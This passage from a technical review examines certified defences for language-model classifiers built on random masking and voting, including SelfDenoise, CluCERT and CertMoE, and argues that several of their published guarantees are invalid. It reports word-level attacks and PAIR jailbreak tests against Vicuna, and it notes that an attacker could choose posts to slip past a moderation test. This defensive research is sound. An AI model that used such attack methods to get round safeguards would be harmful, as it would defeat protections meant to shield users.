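One example in the prompt turns "reassembled from ___ cutting-room ___" into "reassembled from the cutting-room floor". The model guesses the new words, so they add no evidence about the masked ones. If the last word of "The film was dull" is masked, the model may well fill in "great". Restoration can help only by turning the masked copy into ordinary prose, which the model handles better than text full of gaps.

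The certificate survives because RanMASK's proof works for any base classifier that sees only the masked copy. If m is a masked copy, D the restoration step and f the classification step, the two steps together form a single classifier:

h(m) = f(D(m))

Copies that hide all of the attacker's changes are the same for both texts, so h gives each label with the same probability for both. The proof requires only these equal probabilities, so it still holds when the model chooses its words at random and two identical copies may get different labels. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) states the equivalent result for images, where a separate network removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the picture.

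The proof would fail if D could also see the unmasked text, because it could then copy the attacker's word back into every copy.

### Results with Alpaca

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, ran their main tests on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They certified 100 texts per dataset, using 500 copies of each text. When 5% of the words could be changed, they report certified accuracy 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These must be relative gains, because a difference in percentage points on 100 texts would be a whole number.

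Filling in the masks probably contributed almost nothing to these certificates. For each percentage of changed words, Ji and colleagues used the masking rate that did best on validation texts. On SST-2, SelfDenoise's best rates were 20% to 30% when up to 4% of the words were changed, and 70% to 90% for larger changes. On AG News, the best rate was 50% when up to 2% of the words were changed, and 70% to 90% for larger changes.

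As with RanMASK, a masking rate of 50% or less cannot certify one changed word. The low rates did well because 4% of a 20-word sentence and 2% of a 40-word news item are less than one word, which leaves nothing to certify. At every chosen rate high enough to certify a real change, SelfDenoise deletes the masks, so its advantage over RanMASK there comes from removing symbols that Alpaca was not trained to handle. It is then similar to CERT-ED without the fine-tuning, although its certificate covers only replacements.

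The certificates may also inherit a weakness from RanMASK, because Zhang and colleagues follow its certification procedure and mention both β = 1 and the unsafe approximation β = p_c(x).

Ji and colleagues also attacked 200 texts per dataset, this time masking only 5% of the words:

| Defence | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextBugger | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger |
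|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

SelfDenoise raised accuracy under attack by 10 to 16 points with little effect on clean accuracy. Some of this gain may come from the vote hindering the attacker's search, as it did when Zeng and colleagues masked 5% of the words. Both attack programs also misspell words, and Alpaca may have corrected the misspellings while it rewrote the sentences. That would be a real benefit, but an ordinary spell-checker might provide much of it.

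This comparison used RanMASK without its usual fine-tuning, so the results show how much restoration helps a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, not which method is better. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classified 92.0% of AG News texts correctly with 80% of the words hidden. Alpaca classified 85.0% correctly with every word visible. A developer with labelled examples may therefore do better with the smaller RoBERTa.

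### CluCERT: synonyms and a filter

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, tries to make restoration cheaper and the vote more decisive:

1. A language model rates the importance of each word, and the program keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. For each copy, the program masks random positions in this shortened text.
3. It replaces each masked word with a synonym, using WordNet (a database of word meanings) and lists of words with similar vectors.
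4. It represents each copy as a vector, groups similar copies together and discards all but the largest group. In the experiments, it used BERT to measure how similar each copy was to the original and applied a minimum similarity.
5. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the commonest label wins.

The program certifies label c if, for every other label j,

p_c − p_j > 2γΔ

As in RanMASK, p_c is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, p_j is an upper bound on the other label's share, and Δ is the share of copies that keep at least one changed word. The factor γ is the highest probability that a change flips the label of such a copy. *CluCERT* repeats RanMASK's error by assuming that a copy's label is independent of whether it contains a changed word, and so sets γ to roughly p_c.

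The published average radii for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, are:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without the filter | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

All four rows use the shortened texts. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and the label is the final number.

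### Why CluCERT's radii are not guarantees

The proof assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the masks cover every changed word. This holds if the masks are left in place, but not if they are replaced with synonyms of the hidden words. Suppose an attacker changes "The film was dull" to "The film was great". When the program masks the last word, it might fill in "boring" for the original text and "excellent" for the altered one. The change then affects every copy, so all the votes can switch. SAFER also uses synonyms, but its proof allows for the difference between the two sets of possible replacements.

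The filter would invalidate the guarantee even if the synonyms did not. In a constructed example, 60% of the copies of a review get the label positive and 40% negative, and the grouping happens to separate them. The largest group contains only positive copies, so the filtered vote is unanimous. An attacker then changes a word that appears in 15% of the copies, and all those copies switch from positive to negative. Negative copies now lead 55% to 45%, and the filtered vote is unanimous for the wrong label. With γ = 1, the test would subtract 30 points from the original lead of 100 and certify the original label. Without the filter, the original lead would be 20 points, and the test would correctly not certify the label.

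*CluCERT*'s theorem about the filter shows only that a larger lead gives a larger calculated radius, not that the radius is still valid after filtering.

The shortening step causes another problem, because the radius counts changes to the shortened text but an attacker edits the full text. One new word could alter the importance ratings and so change which other words remain.

The GSM8K results provide a simple check on the method. If "Ann has 3 pens and buys 2 more" becomes "Ann has 3 pens and buys 4 more", the answer should change from 5 to 7. A model that solves both versions has a true radius of zero on the first, since the bound is supposed to cover any replacement. Masking doesn't hide the new number, because the program replaces it with a synonym if one exists. An average radius above one therefore means that many certificates are false or that the model's answers often don't depend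 on the numbers in the question.

Noise that depends on the input can still give valid certificates, but it needs its own proof, as AdaptDel did. Huang and colleagues describe work on images that derived a certificate for input-dependent Gaussian noise but found that the noise level could vary only a little in practice.

CluCERT's results under attack do not depend on the proof. With Vicuna, an open language model, TextBugger's success rate on AG News was 47.1% against RanMASK, 34.4% against SelfDenoise and 29.8% against CluCERT. On SST-2, the rates were 52.3%, 44.6% and 41.3%. These results are some evidence that the filter and the shortening help against existing attack programs, though, as with other defenses that vote, it is unclear how well those programs can search against the vote.

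### The cost of one certified answer

SelfDenoise certifies a text using 500 copies. If the model fills in the masks, this takes 1,000 model calls, because each copy needs one call to restore it and one to classify it. If the program deletes the masks instead, it takes 500. CluCERT makes 1,000 copies and needs up to 1,000 calls to label them, plus a few to rate the words. RanMASK uses 6,000 copies and CERT-ED uses 5,000, but both classify them with RoBERTa, a much smaller model.

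*CluCERT* reports a 6.8-fold speed-up over SelfDenoise, mainly from replacing the restoration calls with a synonym lookup. However, SelfDenoise already makes no restoration calls at the high masking rates that can certify a change.

More copies add little to a certificate for text once the vote is nearly unanimous. For a 40-word text with four words visible in each copy, an error rate of 0.05 and β = 1, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies the prediction against five changed words. A unanimous vote of 500 copies certifies it against six, the most this masking rate allows.

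For images, the radius is a continuous distance and grows steadily with the number of copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about a picture. They add Gaussian noise to the picture and leave the text of the question alone. If most inputs have a clear winning label, they estimate that n copies give this fraction of the radius that unlimited copies would give:

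1 − 1.64z/√n

The value of z depends on the error rate and is 3.29 for an error rate of 0.001. The formula gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In tests with LLaVA 1.6, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000, as predicted. On four A100 graphics processors, 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single copy, because the processors handled them in parallel. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. These results support using fewer copies, but the formula does not apply to certificates that count changed words.

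Accepting a weaker guarantee can save much more computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the certification with a quick test on a single noisy copy. They use unlabelled examples to set the test's threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs pass after an attack has flipped their label. With that share set at 5%, 56% of ImageNet images passed the test, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The method ran the model 51 times per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those runs were used to choose the label.

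This guarantee holds only on average across inputs. It also assumes that the unaltered inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold. That assumption is doubtful in moderation, because an attacker can also choose the original post and might keep to the kinds of post on which the test fails.

### From a generated answer to a label

A certificate requires a fixed set of labels, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. If each wording counted as a separate class, the answers to the different copies would rarely agree. Seferis and colleagues therefore pass each answer to a second model, the judge, which labels it harmful or harmless. They also suggest using a robot's fixed list of commands as the classes, or having the judge group answers that mean the same thing.

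The answering model and the judge together form one base classifier, so the usual proof applies to the judge's verdict. If the verdict is "harmless", no permitted change to the input can turn it into "harmful". The wording of the answer can still vary from run to run, and the judge can be wrong.

To allow for the judge's mistakes, Seferis and colleagues assume that it mislabels both kinds of answer at the same rate ε. If q is the share of answers that it calls harmless, the true share is

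p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. They conclude that when q is above one half, q is a lower bound on p for any error rate below one half, even if that rate is unknown.

That conclusion fails if the judge makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose 40% of the answers are harmless, and the judge approves 30% of the harmful ones but never rejects a harmless one. It then labels 58% of the answers harmless, so the majority verdict is wrong even though the judge errs on only 18% of the answers. It would be safer to present the certificate as a guarantee about the verdict alone.

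Seferis and colleagues leave noise on words and characters to later work. Random masking is one form of such noise. Ji and colleagues used it with a judge to protect Vicuna against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They took a vote over ten masked copies of each prompt and returned one of the answers on the winning side.

Vicuna without a defence recognised and refused 28% of 50 harmful requests under PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request up to 20 times. When 30% of the words were masked, it refused 66% with RanMASK and 68% with SelfDenoise, a difference of one request. These rates are test results and do not certify robustness.

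### Tests on newer models

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison on newer language models. It applies RanMASK and SelfDenoise to three mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, both from 2024. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each word piece to only a few of them. On SST-2, standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates from existing methods, although valid certificates should almost never break.

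RanMASK's approximation of β, its extra word, and attacks on the model itself instead of on the vote are more likely causes than the routing, which Wang and colleagues blame. A changed word can send the text to different experts, and they think this turns the model into a different function. But the proof does not depend on what happens inside the model. The same masked copy goes to the same experts and gets the same label, unless the routing also depends on other texts processed at the same time.

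Their own method first certifies that the choice of experts stays within a fixed pool, then certifies the label using only that pool. This reduced the share of broken certificates to zero and roughly doubled the running time. The improvement does not prove that routing caused the broken certificates, because the added condition can also make certificates smaller or rarer.

No published study appears to have compared RanMASK, SelfDenoise, CERT-ED and CluCERT with one another on the leading models of 2026.
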